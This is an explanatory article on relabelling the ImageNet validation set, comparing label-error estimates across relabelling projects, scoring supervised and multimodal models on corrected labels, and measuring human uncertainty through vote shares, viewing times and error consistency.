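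2. **Studying similar classes together.** The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups, with a median of seven classes per group. They started from WordNet's hierarchy but had to rearrange much of it by hand. The largest group was birds, with 59 classes.
3. **Writing definitions.** Annotators looked through the images of each class, read up on it and wrote a working definition in a shared table. They used Wikipedia and iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs of species. If a name was misleading or the images were mixed, they settled the definition with the researchers in a group chat.
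4. **Drawing boxes.** Annotators drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. A woollen cardigan, for instance, is both "cardigan" and "wool". They also marked special cases such as toys and reflections.
5. **Using suggestions.** OWLv2, a program that locates objects, proposed five boxes per image. Below the image, annotators saw OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes with example pictures. They could ignore all of these.
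6. **Recording doubt.** Annotators could mark an object "not sure", which sent it to a later check, or mark the whole image as containing no ImageNet class. If they had any doubt, they were supposed to choose "not sure".

The annotators started from the images and worked out what each class name had to mean, which reverses the original procedure. The researchers preferred renaming a class to discarding its images. This keeps the test set intact, but a class can end up meaning something nobody would guess from its original name.

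The boxes show which object each label refers to, so another person can check it, but they don't help when the object itself is hard to identify. The annotators changed the label of one snake photograph from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", two species that a non-expert could hardly tell apart. They confirmed the change with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

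To check consistency, Volkov and colleagues regularly gave the same images to several annotators without telling them. These control sets usually covered two or three classes, often from one group. Annotators whose work fell below the standard got feedback and reviewed their labels. The comparisons also revealed cases that the guidelines didn't cover, so the researchers revised the guidelines several times. They don't report how often the annotators agreed on the control sets, so it is hard to judge how much the final labels depend on who worked on an image.

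### From every object to the noticeable ones

At first, the annotators had to label every object from an ImageNet class, which gave inconsistent results. One photograph with the original label "balloon" also contains a minivan and car wheels that are only a few dozen pixels across. A photograph of a fountain contains people whose T-shirts and socks are just as small. An annotator who zooms in can work out that a few pale pixels above a shoe are a sock, mostly from knowing where socks are worn. Another annotator won't look that closely, so their labels will differ even though neither has made a mistake.

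Volkov and colleagues therefore changed the instruction to cover only objects that stand out when a person first looks at the image. They say the result includes at least everything a person notices within five seconds. People still differ in what they notice, which the researchers list as one of the remaining sources of variation, but the new rule leaves out the objects annotators were least likely to agree on.

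The choice also affects how strict the test is. Under multi-label accuracy, listing many tiny objects gives a model more ways to be right. If the list is shorter, a model that correctly answers "sock" may be marked wrong, but this is probably rare because few models are likely to name a sock in a picture of a fountain. The problem would matter more in a test where models had to list everything in an image.

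### Checking the labels against GPT-4o

By the 2026 study, the group had relabelled 625 classes, or 31,250 images, including dogs but leaving out most wildlife. Kisel and colleagues used these labels to test whether a multimodal language model could find mistakes that trained annotators had missed.

The researchers sent back to annotators 2,972 images whose new labels did not include the original one. For each image, annotators saw four anonymous answers in random order: the original label, the first-pass label, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, an image-text model. The main results concern the roughly 1,520 images for which GPT-4o had named a valid class that was not among the first-pass labels. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' published figures.

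| What annotators did | First pass gave one class (about 990 images) | First pass gave several (about 530 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Added GPT-4o's answer to the label | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept at least part of the label and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Made some other change | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators thus adopted or added GPT-4o's answer for 52.6% of the disputed images with one class and 49.5% of those with several. This comes to about 780 images, or 2.5% of the 31,250. These images were unusually hard, since the first pass had overruled the original label and GPT-4o had then disagreed with the first pass. The figures don't measure how often GPT-4o would improve a label on an ordinary image, or cover errors that the original label and the first pass share, because images where those two agreed were never sent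 back.

Annotators completely rejected the first-pass label in 50.6% of the disputed images with one class, or about 500 images. The first pass had made 1,894 such corrections, so about a quarter of them were rejected when checked again. A new label that contradicts the original is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it, and anyone who uses relabelled data should check those images first.

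It is less clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o. Annotators would have changed some labels anyway after looking at hard images again with better guidelines, as they did in the 16.5% of single-class cases where they accepted neither the old label nor GPT-4o's answer. The suggestions may also have swayed them, even with the sources hidden. The study could have measured this with a comparison group that saw no suggestions, or one that saw plausible wrong answers, but it had neither. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. This is likely, since each got some things right that the other missed or rejected, but the study did not test it against independent expert labels.

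The result changed how ReImageNet worked. In a second pass over the images, annotators see answers from multimodal language models instead of OpenCLIP's list. SAM 3, a program that outlines objects, turns these answers into suggested boxes, and the definition of each suggested class appears next to the image. Annotators then look for missed objects, check existing labels against the finished definitions and add marks that the researchers introduced partway through.

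This pass was still going on when the paper appeared. In May 2026, the dataset page for *ReImageNet* reported that 32.7% of the images had several classes and 4.7% had none, whereas the paper gives 33.3% and 3.8%. The share with no class fell by the equivalent of more than 400 images, presumably because annotators found valid objects that they had missed. Older relabellings have changed too. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, now distributes the labels of Shankar and colleagues with corrections from Vasudevan and colleagues. Anyone who reports a score on relabelled images should therefore say which version of the labels they used.

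### What the annotators found

Volkov and colleagues sorted all 50,000 images by how many classes they contain and whether the original label is one of them:

| Classes in the image | Original label correct | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 images, or 12.1% of the validation set. Nearly a third of these contain no ImageNet class. Of the 16,666 images with more than one class, about half have exactly two and 970 have six or more. The original label is correct and complete for only 57% of the validation set.

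### Why the projects report different numbers

Published figures for the share of images with several classes run from 11% to 33%, and those for wrong labels from under 6% to about 20%. Volkov and colleagues compared their labels with those of earlier projects, and their counts give the following shares of the images that each project covered:

| Project | Images covered | Several classes | Has new labels, but not the original one | No label |
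|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

The 11% from Northcutt and colleagues doesn't belong in the same column. Their algorithm flagged 5,440 images and suggested one alternative class for each, and 11% of these images show both the original class and the alternative. Their later review included unflagged images and implies about 9.5% for the whole set, but it still counts only the suggested alternative. For example, an image with a computer mouse and a desk would not count if the algorithm had suggested "keyboard" and the image showed no keyboard.

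Some of the other differences come from how thoroughly people checked the images. Beyer and colleagues left about half of the images unchecked, each with a single label. About 29% of the checked images had several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's figure. However, the checked images were the ones on which models disagreed, so they probably contained more objects than average. Shankar and colleagues' short candidate lists probably left out some smaller objects.

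Other differences come from what counts as a second class. Beyer and colleagues accepted synonyms as separate labels, and Tsipras and colleagues allowed only one label per object. ReImageNet's annotators chose one of two synonyms but used several labels for a woollen cardigan or an agaric. This has little effect on the total. Volkov and colleagues counted boxes and found only 912 images that have several labels just because one object has several names. Without them, the share of images with several labels would still be 31.5%. The researchers attribute their high figure to the original instruction to label everything, so some of it probably comes from small objects that the later instruction would leave out. Every object has a box, so a recount without the smallest ones could measure this.

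Different definitions of a label error also explain much of the range in estimated error rates. Northcutt and colleagues' two totals, 5.83% and about 20%, fall to 3.4% and about 9% when limited to images that reviewers agreed don't show the original class. The remaining gap is mostly due to how thoroughly the images were checked, because the 3.4% figure leaves out errors in images that the algorithm never flagged.

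ReImageNet's 12% is still higher than 9%, a larger gap than chance would explain in a sample of nearly 2,000 images. This is probably because its annotators studied similar classes together. The figure for Tsipras and colleagues is high because each object got only one label, so annotators could choose a synonym or another terrier breed even when the original label was correct.

The difference from Shankar and colleagues' results is harder to explain. Their reviewers were also careful and studied similar classes, but they rejected the original label or left the image unlabelled in only about 4.5% of cases. They may have missed errors among species they didn't know well. The weasel check supports this, since the expert could confirm only 73 of 200 labels, but those classes are exceptionally bad and make up only 0.4% of the validation set. ReImageNet's annotators were not wildlife experts either,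 and the GPT-4o study suggests that some of their corrections were wrong before the second pass. The true figure could lie between those of the two projects. Specialists would need to judge the images where the projects' labels differ to find out.

### Limits of the new labels

All seven annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia. They had to go online to learn about some classes, such as the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women, and may have missed distinctions that are obvious to people who see abayas every day. They also relied on online research for species, so the new labels are least reliable for closely related animals.

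The shared table of definitions makes the labels consistent, but if a definition is wrong, every image with that class will be mislabelled in the same way. Control sets can't reveal this, because all the annotators follow the same table and will agree with each other.

Model suggestions can also distort the scores. If an annotator accepts a language model's wrong answer, later models that make the same mistake will be marked correct. Volkov and colleagues raise this problem for newer tests that are labelled by models. It is less of a risk in ReImageNet because a person makes each decision, but Qwen3-VL, one of the models that suggested labels in the 2026 study, is also scored on the finished labels. It would be safer to score each model on labels that it did not help suggest.

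The definitions come from the validation images, and the researchers make no claims about the training set. A supervised model may have learned "canoe" mostly from pictures of canoes, and correcting the validation labels doesn't change what it learned.

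## Scoring models on corrected labels

Once annotators have decided which classes an image shows, a model's answer is counted as correct if it is one of those classes. The score also depends on how the tester treats synonyms and images that show no ImageNet class. With language models, it depends on how the tester asks for an answer too, which can change the score more than correcting the labels does.

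### Multi-label accuracy

Let Lᵢ be the set of classes that annotators found in image i, and pᵢ the model's first answer. The tester first widens the set to allow for classes that people can't tell apart in photographs. Kisel and colleagues treat "laptop" and "notebook" as interchangeable, along with "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and several other pairs. Some of these are real distinctions that photographs rarely show, such as "library" and "bookstore". Write Lᵢ* for Lᵢ plus the partner of every class in it that has one. The answer earns αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. Over n images,

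per-image multi-label accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢ

If the annotators found a laptop and a desk in an image, a prediction of "laptop", "notebook" or "desk" scores 1 and "lamp" scores 0. Kisel and colleagues accept the same pairs of synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", when they score models on the original labels, so synonyms don't add to the gains they report.

The per-class form takes the average within each class first. If n_c images have the original label c, and there are C classes,

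per-class multi-label accuracy = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σᵢ αᵢ, where the inner sum covers the images of class c

Per-image and per-class accuracy are equal on the full validation set, which has 50 images per class, but they can differ once images are removed. Suppose one class keeps all 50 images and a model gets 45 right, while another keeps 10 and the model gets 5 right. Per-image accuracy is 50/60, or 83%, and per-class accuracy is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%.

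TensorFlow recommends the per-class form for the labels of Shankar and colleagues, because its recipe removes more images from some classes than from others. The recipe drops drawings, heavily edited pictures and every image whose original label is wrong or unclear. It also counts an answer as correct if the reviewers could not agree on it. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows this recipe. A model therefore never loses points for repeating a wrong original label, because the recipe removes those images.

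### Images with no valid class

ReImageNet has 1,886 images that show none of the 1,000 classes. In their earlier relabelling of 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues counted any answer for such an image as correct, since it had no meaningful label to compare the answer with. Volkov and colleagues leave these images out. Applying the formula to an empty set of labels would count every answer as wrong.

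A program that copied the original label of every image would be right for 28,685 images with one class and 15,279 with several, or 43,964 in all. It would be wrong for the other 6,036, which give ReImageNet's 12.1% error rate and include the 1,886 with no class. The table compares copying with EVA-02, a supervised model, and GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model. The models' scores in the first row come from Volkov and colleagues, and the rest follows by arithmetic.

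| Treatment of the 1,886 images | Copying the original labels | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 43,964 / 48,114 = 91.4% | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| Count any answer as correct | 45,850 / 50,000 = 91.7% | 91.7% | 78.5% |
| Count any answer as wrong | 43,964 / 50,000 = 87.9% | 87.9% | 74.7% |

The choice has a larger effect on how much a model seems to gain from the new labels. GPT-5.4 gains 5.1 points if images with no valid class are left out of both scores, but would gain 7.2 if any answer to them counted as correct. EVA-02's gain would rise from 0.05 points to 1.0. The extra gain comes from images where the model's answer did not match the original label. The published scores imply that EVA-02 matched the original label on about 75% of the images with no valid class and GPT-5.4 on about 40%.

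These matches are all wrong answers, but the model didn't necessarily learn them from ImageNet's errors. For example, ImageNet has no class for seagulls, so "albatross" is a natural choice for a model, and a worker checking search results might also accept it.

### Equal totals from different answers

On the 48,114 images that can be scored, copying the original labels gets 91.37% and EVA-02 gets 91.38%, but their scores on individual groups of images differ.

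| Images | Number | Copying | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, original label right | 28,685 | 100% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| One class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 0% | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 100% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| Several classes, original label not among them | 1,387 | 0% | 29.8% | 40.2% |

EVA-02 misclassifies about 1,390 images that the original labels get right, and correctly classifies about 1,400 that they get wrong. It therefore makes almost the same number of mistakes as the original labels, but many of them are on different images.

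Beyer and colleagues made the same comparison in 2020. Against their new labels, the original labels scored 90.02%, slightly below two models, Noisy Student (90.55%) and BiT-L (90.54%). They concluded that the original labels might soon stop being useful for evaluating models. The groups in the table support this, because a model that stops repeating a labelling error loses points under the original labels.

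### Who gains from the corrections, and why

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original labels and on ReImageNet's, excluding images with no class from both scores. With ReImageNet's labels, the three multimodal language models gained 5.1 to 6.1 points and the three image-text models gained 2.3 to 3.0. The other four models gained between 0.05 and 1.2. Three of these, EVA-02 and two EfficientNet models, are supervised. The fourth, DINOv3, learns without labels, but the team scored it by comparing each image with labelled ImageNet training images.

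Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that rely less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. If supervised models have learned ImageNet's label errors, they lose points on corrected labels. But multi-label scoring also accepts more answers, so a language model that used to be marked wrong for naming a second object has more to gain, whatever it was trained on.

Kisel and colleagues' figures for the 625 classes make it possible to separate these effects. For each model, they report the share of images that it gets right under both sets of labels. From this one can work out how many answers became right and how many became wrong among the 31,250 images:

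| Source of the change | GPT-4o | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labels accepted, and free credit for images with no class | +1,860 | +930 |
| Original label wrong, model names a valid class | +1,130 | +840 |
| Original label wrong, model repeats it | −1,130 | −1,800 |
| Total | +1,860 (6.0 points) | −30 (−0.1 points) |

Leniency accounts for essentially all of GPT-4o's gain. It also gives EVA-02 about 3 points, but EVA-02 loses them because it repeats so many wrong labels. Of the 2,972 images that show a valid class but have a wrong original label, EVA-02 repeats the wrong label for 61% and GPT-4o for 38%. The two models' totals differ by about 1,890 images, of which leniency explains about 930 and the wrong labels about 960.

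GPT-4o's 38% suggests that many of these repeats are ordinary confusions between similar classes. But EVA-02 is the better classifier overall, so it should make fewer of those confusions. Yet it came 12th of 13 models on images with a single class and a wrong original label, while InternVL3.5, a language model that came 11th overall, came first. GPT-4o's suggestions can't have caused this pattern, because the scores use the annotators' first-pass labels, which they chose before seeing the suggestions.

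The weasel photographs provide another check, since an expert relabelled them. Kisel and colleagues scored models on 159 of them. On the 112 with a correct original label, EVA-02 got 90% right, GPT-4o 88% and SigLIP 2, an image-text model, 93%. On the 47 with a wrong one, EVA-02 got 57%, GPT-4o 74% and SigLIP 2 89%. The models seem about equally good at recognising these animals, so the gap on the mislabelled images is good evidence that EVA-02 has learned some of the errors. The sample is small, though, and GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 were given the corrected class name "domestic ferret", which EVA-02 doesn't use.

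Training experiments show that wrong labels harm models, but it is less clear whether learning the errors also helps models score higher on the original labels. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with BiT-L's predictions. After 900 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 trained on the remaining images scored 83.3% on the new validation labels, compared with 81.6% without the cleaning. Its score on the original labels also rose, from 75.9% to 77.4%. If learning the errors had been a large advantage, that score should have fallen. However, BiT-L was itself trained on ImageNet labels, so the cleaning probably missed errors that run through a whole class, which are the most useful ones for a model to learn. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) instead gave the training images several labels tied to locations. Of the training methods it compared, only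 this one raised multi-label scores markedly.

Volkov and colleagues also checked whether accepting more labels per image makes the test easier. If it did, scores should rise with the number of labels, but they hardly do. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one class and 92.3% on those with six or more, and GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% and 79.0%. Extra labels could still help, because images with many labels tend to be complex scenes with small objects, and the researchers point out that this offsets the advantage of having more correct answers.

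A stricter test uses 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 falls from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops. The largest SigLIP 2 model falls less, from 89.0% to 78.9%, and overtakes EVA-02. EVA-02's lead over Gemma 4, a language model, shrinks from 16 points to 12. Part of EVA-02's advantage may therefore depend on how ImageNet pictures are usually framed. Cropping also removes context, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone.

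### How the rankings change

New labels changed older models' scores much more than their ranking. Shankar and colleagues found that multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy across 72 models, with few changes in rank. Beyer and colleagues found a weaker relationship between scores on the original and new labels among stronger models. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

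In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues reported a larger change. The 34 models they compared ranked in almost the same order on the full corrected set as on the original labels. The change appeared when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

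These images make up 2.9% of the test set once images without an agreed label are removed. To find out when they would change the overall ranking, the researchers simulated test sets with fewer correctly labelled images. If there are M relabelled images and B others, and a share x of the others is removed, the relabelled share is

M / (M + (1 − x)B)

ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when this share reaches about 9%. With M = 1,428 and B = 47,084, that means removing about 69% of the other images. The ranking could therefore reverse on much noisier datasets, but ResNet-50 still ranks above ResNet-18 on ImageNet itself.

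The way these images were chosen also probably favours ResNets, because a ResNet-50 proposed all the new labels. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether the larger models had learned errors from the training set, had been tuned to errors in the validation set, or were more sensitive to the change in labels. ReImageNet shows no comparable reversal among its three supervised models, which all score between 35.6% and 36.7% on mislabelled images with one class.

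ReImageNet changes some of the middle ranks. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stay first and second, and the three language models stay at the bottom. But EfficientNetV2 falls from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh, as image-text models overtake them. Kisel and colleagues found the same two drops on their 625 classes. The margins are small. EfficientNetV2 is 0.2 points, or about 100 images, behind fourth place.

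The choice of relabelling can matter more. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on earlier sets of labels, leaving out the images that had no label in the set being used. The second column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the original label counts as correct in each set.

| Labels | Copying the original labels | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 90.3% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
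| Shankar and colleagues | 97.7% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 91.4% | 91.4% | 77.6% |

The sets cover different numbers of images, but EVA-02 scores about 91% on the original labels of each, so the samples don't explain the spread. Its score on the corrected labels closely follows the share of original labels that the annotators accepted. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 points on one set and 18 on another, even though each model's answers stayed the same. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that two relabellings disagreed on 14% of ImageNet's images, so it reports its results for both, which is sensible for any comparison between supervised models and language models.

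### Getting a class out of a language model

Kisel and colleagues compared three ways of matching a language model's written answer to one of the 1,000 classes.

Multiple choice is the easiest test for GPT-4o. On 625 images, one from each class, it chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random classes. The rate fell to 90.7% when the alternatives were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when GPT-4o had to choose from all 1,000 classes. About 14% of the original labels in this sample were wrong, so to score 99.6%, GPT-4o must have accepted wrong labels when the other options were worse.

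The second method gives the model the full list of class names and asks it to choose one. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used all 1,000 names with GPT-4o and two other models, and told them to guess if they were unsure. Kisel and colleagues did this later, though they describe themselves as the first to use the full list.

Even when given the list of class names, models sometimes give an answer that isn't on it. GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. Many of these answers differ from a listed name only in wording. About a third of GPT-4o's were part of a listed name. Instead of counting them all as wrong, the tester can find the class name closest to each answer with a text encoder, a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. This raised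 LLaVA-OneVision's score on the corrected labels from 52.8% to 62.8% and GPT-4o's from 81.3% to 82.4%. Answers from outside the list were most common for images with no valid class, where they may well be the most accurate description available.

In the third method, the model gets no list of classes. It describes the main object in its own words, and a text encoder finds the closest class. Qwen3-VL did better this way than with the list (76.7% against 74.4%), but GPT-4o did worse (77.6% against 82.4%). The same answers from Qwen3-VL scored anywhere from 65.7% to 76.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether the researchers put the class names into short sentences first. Volkov and colleagues used only free descriptions for ReImageNet. If GPT-5.4 benefits from a list as much as GPT-4o did, its score of 77.6% would have been several points higher with one.

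Smaller details can also distort the results:

- **Answer format.** Asking for a class number instead of a name cut Qwen3-VL's score on the corrected labels from 72.2% to 57.3%, and GPT-4o's from 81.9% to 78.1%.
- **Images per request.** LLaVA-OneVision fell from 52.0% with one image per request to 35.4% with ten. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL hardly changed.
- **Order.** When all the images in a request had the same original label, GPT-4o's score on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because it often gave the whole group one answer. A tester who sends the images one class at a time could inflate the score without noticing.

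The gain from corrected labels varies much less between scoring methods than the scores do. With or without the list, and with or without matching for answers outside it, GPT-4o gained 5.9 to 6.7 points on the 625 classes and Qwen3-VL gained 7.5 to 7.9. Language models therefore gain more than supervised models whichever of these methods is used, but the size of the remaining gap depends on the method.

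## Telling an ambiguous image from a model failure

EVA-02 still gets about 4,150 images wrong under ReImageNet's corrected labels. Each mistake could have one of three causes, and the score doesn't show which.

| Cause | What people do if they know the classes and have time to look | How to score the image |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong or incomplete | Agree on a class that the key leaves out | Correct the key |
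| The image does not settle the answer | Disagree, or find that they can't tell | Accept every plausible class, or leave the image out |
| The image settles the answer and the model misses it | Agree with the key | Count the mistake |

The school bus labelled "passenger car" is mislabelled. The image of a shore is ambiguous, because Shankar and colleagues could not tell from the picture whether the shore belonged to a lake or to the sea. The suspension bridge that EVA-02 classifies as a pier is a model failure.

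When every model misclassifies an image, the most common cause is a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports 1,892 validation images that 66 supervised classifiers all got wrong. ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about only 59 of them. Of the other 1,833, 61% had a wrong label, and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, about 200 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object.

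The 59 unsure cases probably understate how many images are ambiguous, because one annotator can be sure of an answer that another would reject. Researchers need answers from many people to find the rest.

### Fifty votes per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected such answers for the test set of CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". They hired 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, with no time limit. An obvious image came up every 20 trials, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 votes on 10,000 images, or about 51 per image.

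The vote shares for an image form its soft label. If 60% of people choose "cat" and 40% choose "dog", the soft label is 0.6 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. A hard label would give "cat" the full 1. To compare a model with the votes, Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy. If h(c) is the share of people who chose class c and m(c) is the model's probability for it,

cross-entropy = −Σ_c h(c) ln m(c)

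and lower is better. Here are three hypothetical models on the image with the 60 to 40 split:

| Model's probabilities | Top-1 scoring, label "cat" | Cross-entropy with the hard label | Cross-entropy with the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | Right | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| Cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | Right | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Cat 0.40, dog 0.60 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The model that is 99% sure of "cat" scores best against the hard label and worst against people's votes. The model that leans towards "dog" is wrong under top-1 scoring, but 40% of people also chose "dog", so its answer is weak evidence of a model failure. The same answer would be strong evidence if 98% of people had chosen "cat".

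Fifty votes are enough to tell a divided image from one on which nearly everyone agrees, but they don't measure the split precisely. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat", the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 74%, so "cat" may not be the majority choice.

Votes can also reveal a wrong label. The most common vote differs from the original label for 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* counts these labels as wrong in its analysis of which images models fail on. A large majority against the label is good evidence of an error, while a narrow one may only mean that the image is ambiguous.

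Some of the minority votes are surely careless clicks. To find out whether the votes also contain useful information, Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on both the soft labels and hard labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a set of less similar pictures, such as zebras for the class "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. These gains are small, but the networks trained on soft labels were also far less confident when they were wrong. Networks trained on other kinds of soft label matched human uncertainty less well, which suggests that the votes partly reflect what the pictures look like.

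### Why ImageNet is harder to vote on

Fifty votes on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would come to 2.5 million votes. CIFAR-10H's voters took about 4.5 seconds per image, but they had only ten classes to choose from. The annotator in the 2015 human benchmark needed about a minute per image to choose from 1,000. At that speed, the votes would take about 42,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. A shorter list of classes would save time, but the votes would depend on who or what drew up the list.

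The votes would also be harder to interpret. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes people disagree. They point out that people make so few errors on sharp images with distinct classes that a few votes reveal little. Most ImageNet pictures are much sharper, so people would probably disagree mainly because two names overlap, as with "laptop" and "notebook", or because they don't know the species, rather than because the image is unclear.

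Researchers who test people on ImageNet pictures usually merge the classes. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 groups, such as "dog", "boat" and "fruit", because they could not test enough people on hundreds of classes. They also removed images that showed objects from two groups or required particular cultural knowledge. These choices prevent most disagreements due to ignorance, but researchers then can't tell from the answers whether a photograph is clear enough to distinguish two terrier breeds.

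### How long people have to look

Some images are difficult at first glance but clear after a few seconds. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues measured this for 50 kinds of household object, such as hammers, padlocks and umbrellas. They used all 2,500 ImageNet validation images from these classes and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs people took of objects in their homes.

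The researchers cropped each image around the object and showed it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed immediately to stop people from processing the image further. Viewers then chose one of the 50 class names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, 42 in all, and nobody saw the same image twice. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly.

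Most images turned out to be easy. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of a model's score on these datasets comes from images that people recognise easily. Models did much worse on the slow images, as their published accuracies show:

| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
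| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, an image-text model | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

The columns headed "10 s" cover images that most people recognised only when they had the full 10 seconds. The models had no time limit. On these images, ResNet-50 scored 38 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, compared with 14 points lower on the images people recognised fastest. CLIP's scores on the two datasets were almost the same.

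The mistakes on slow images are mostly model failures, because people can recognise the object given enough time. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 of the images, accuracy was close to 100% at 10 seconds, even on the hardest images. Online it was about 10 points lower, probably because people were distracted. The objects in slow images tend to be blurry, badly lit, partly hidden or unusual, but attentive viewers still recognised them.

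If people still fail after seeing an image for 10 seconds, the image may be ambiguous or its label may be wrong, since viewers who correctly name a mislabelled object are marked wrong however long they look. Mayo and colleagues removed 229 images because of wrong labels, bad crops or repeat viewers, but they did not relabel the rest.

Seven viewers per duration is also a small number. If 60% of all people would recognise an image at 100 milliseconds, there is a 29% chance that fewer than four of seven will, and the image will then seem to need a longer viewing time than it does. Averages over hundreds of images are much more reliable than the viewing time measured for any one image. The method also leaves out two common difficulties of ImageNet, because cropping removes the clutter around the object and the researchers chose classes that were familiar and easy to tell apart.

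### Whether people and models miss the same images

If people and a model get the same images wrong, the images themselves may be the problem. If people get them right, the model is probably at fault. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two observers, and c_obs the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected share would be

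c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 1 if both observers err on exactly the same images and 0 if they overlap no more than chance would produce. Suppose a person and three models each get 80 of 100 images right, so that c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68:

| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
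|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| Model C | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.96 | 0.875 |

All three models have the same accuracy, but 16 of model A's 20 mistakes are on images that the person got right, compared with 2 of model C's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce this overlap, if the remaining answers were independent.

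Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad classes. In one test, the images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.080. The networks were much more like each other, and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network inspired by the brain's visual system.

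The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways. A high κ would not have proved that they recognise objects in the same way, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result.

A difference in accuracy can also lower κ. In a test with black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. Even if the networks had missed every image that people missed, κ could not have exceeded about 0.56.

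Differences between models can also arise by chance. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later benchmark of 52 models and confirmed that people agree with each other more than models agree with people, but many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, because κ is unstable when there are few errors to compare.

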